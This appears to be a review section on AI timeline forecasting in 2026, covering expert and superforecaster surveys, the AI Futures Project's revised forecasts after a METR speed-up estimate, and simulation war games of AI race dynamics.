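The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents the answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

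The AI Futures Project expects similar AI about two decades sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their milestone also requires AI to outperform the top human experts at virtually every task, so a looser definition can't explain the gap. Before that, probably in 2027, they expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much.

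Stronger assumptions about feedback do little to explain the earlier dates for the first milestone, the superhuman researcher. The group's full model, in which automation keeps speeding up research, gives a median date of February 2027 when Lifland and colleagues keep only the simulations that match METR's recent estimate of how much AI speeds up progress at Anthropic. A simpler extrapolation, in which progress continues at its recent pace, gives July or September 2027, only five or seven months later.

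Feedback matters more for what happens next. Someone could accept a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still expect AGI in the 2040s, if they expected returns to research to diminish quickly or other work to be harder to automate. The institute's panelists do not share a model, so readers cannot tell from the median what they assume about either. In a small pilot with the institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. A larger survey with conditional questions like these could separate people who doubt that AI will soon automate research from people who doubt that automated research would cause an explosion.

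The institute's questions need careful reading too. In an earlier survey, it described a "rapid" scenario in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. It asked the experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most closely followed that scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but later corrected it. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario might still give it almost no chance of happening.

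### How the forecasts have fared

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario from April 2025 in which automated research leads to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already slipped to 2028 by then, and describes the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. The group's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less in the meantime. 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026) reports the new model's dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence.

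Forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasting methods based on programmers' productivity and company revenue, because nobody knew what time horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder.

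Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic surprised Lifland and colleagues, who infer from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, the group's 2025 revision moved its assumption about feedback in the wrong direction. But if the overall speed-up was only 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times and the forecast would look much better.

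Other forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI. In a separate 2026 report, the Forecasting Research Institute said recent benchmark results suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents gave an even chance that AI would be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system whose paper had passed peer review by early 2026, though at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower. But AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecasts in its survey of predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Success at predicting benchmarks is only modest support for a forecast of an intelligence explosion, which also requires knowing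 how benchmark gains affect research.

Many of the people who have recently shifted towards earlier dates are responding to the same METR report, so the shift is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. It also notes that even most people who fear extreme risks from AI think those risks are years away rather than months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can lead to very different dates.

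### Playing out the race

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments run war games about an intelligence explosion. Their examples include Intelligence Rising, a game first developed in 2018 and played online since 2020. Its players represent at least four governments or technology companies, such as China, the United States, Google and Microsoft, in a race to develop advanced AI.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 runs of a simulation game over four years and interviews with its three senior facilitators. Races tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had difficulty keeping them robust. Cybersecurity was important in many games, and unexpected crises could suddenly change the course of AI development.

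The designers' assumptions limit what can be learned from these results. The game puts players in a race, so their racing is weak evidence that real governments would do the same. The rules also determine how research leads to more powerful AI, so a sudden acceleration in the game reflects those rules. The agreements players reached are more informative, because they chose to make them even though the game was built around competition. But the conclusions depend on facilitators' judgements, and players in an afternoon's game don't have real companies or countries at risk.

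Researchers could test narrower claims with controlled experiments, for example by paying volunteers according to how well they do in a race and randomly varying whether they can see their rivals' progress. An experiment with both one-off and repeated choices would show whether people behave as Armstrong and colleagues' model or Fudenberg and Koh's predicts, but it would provide no evidence about loop strength.

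Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo polled about 100 people by show of hands at a talk, some 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to develop AI more safely. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, or about one month. A show of hands is a crude measure, and people can see how their colleagues vote. In November, Anthropic decided to delay a training run by at least six weeks, somewhat longer than the audience predicted, but it had not yet fully automated its research and so did not face the choice Kokotajlo described.
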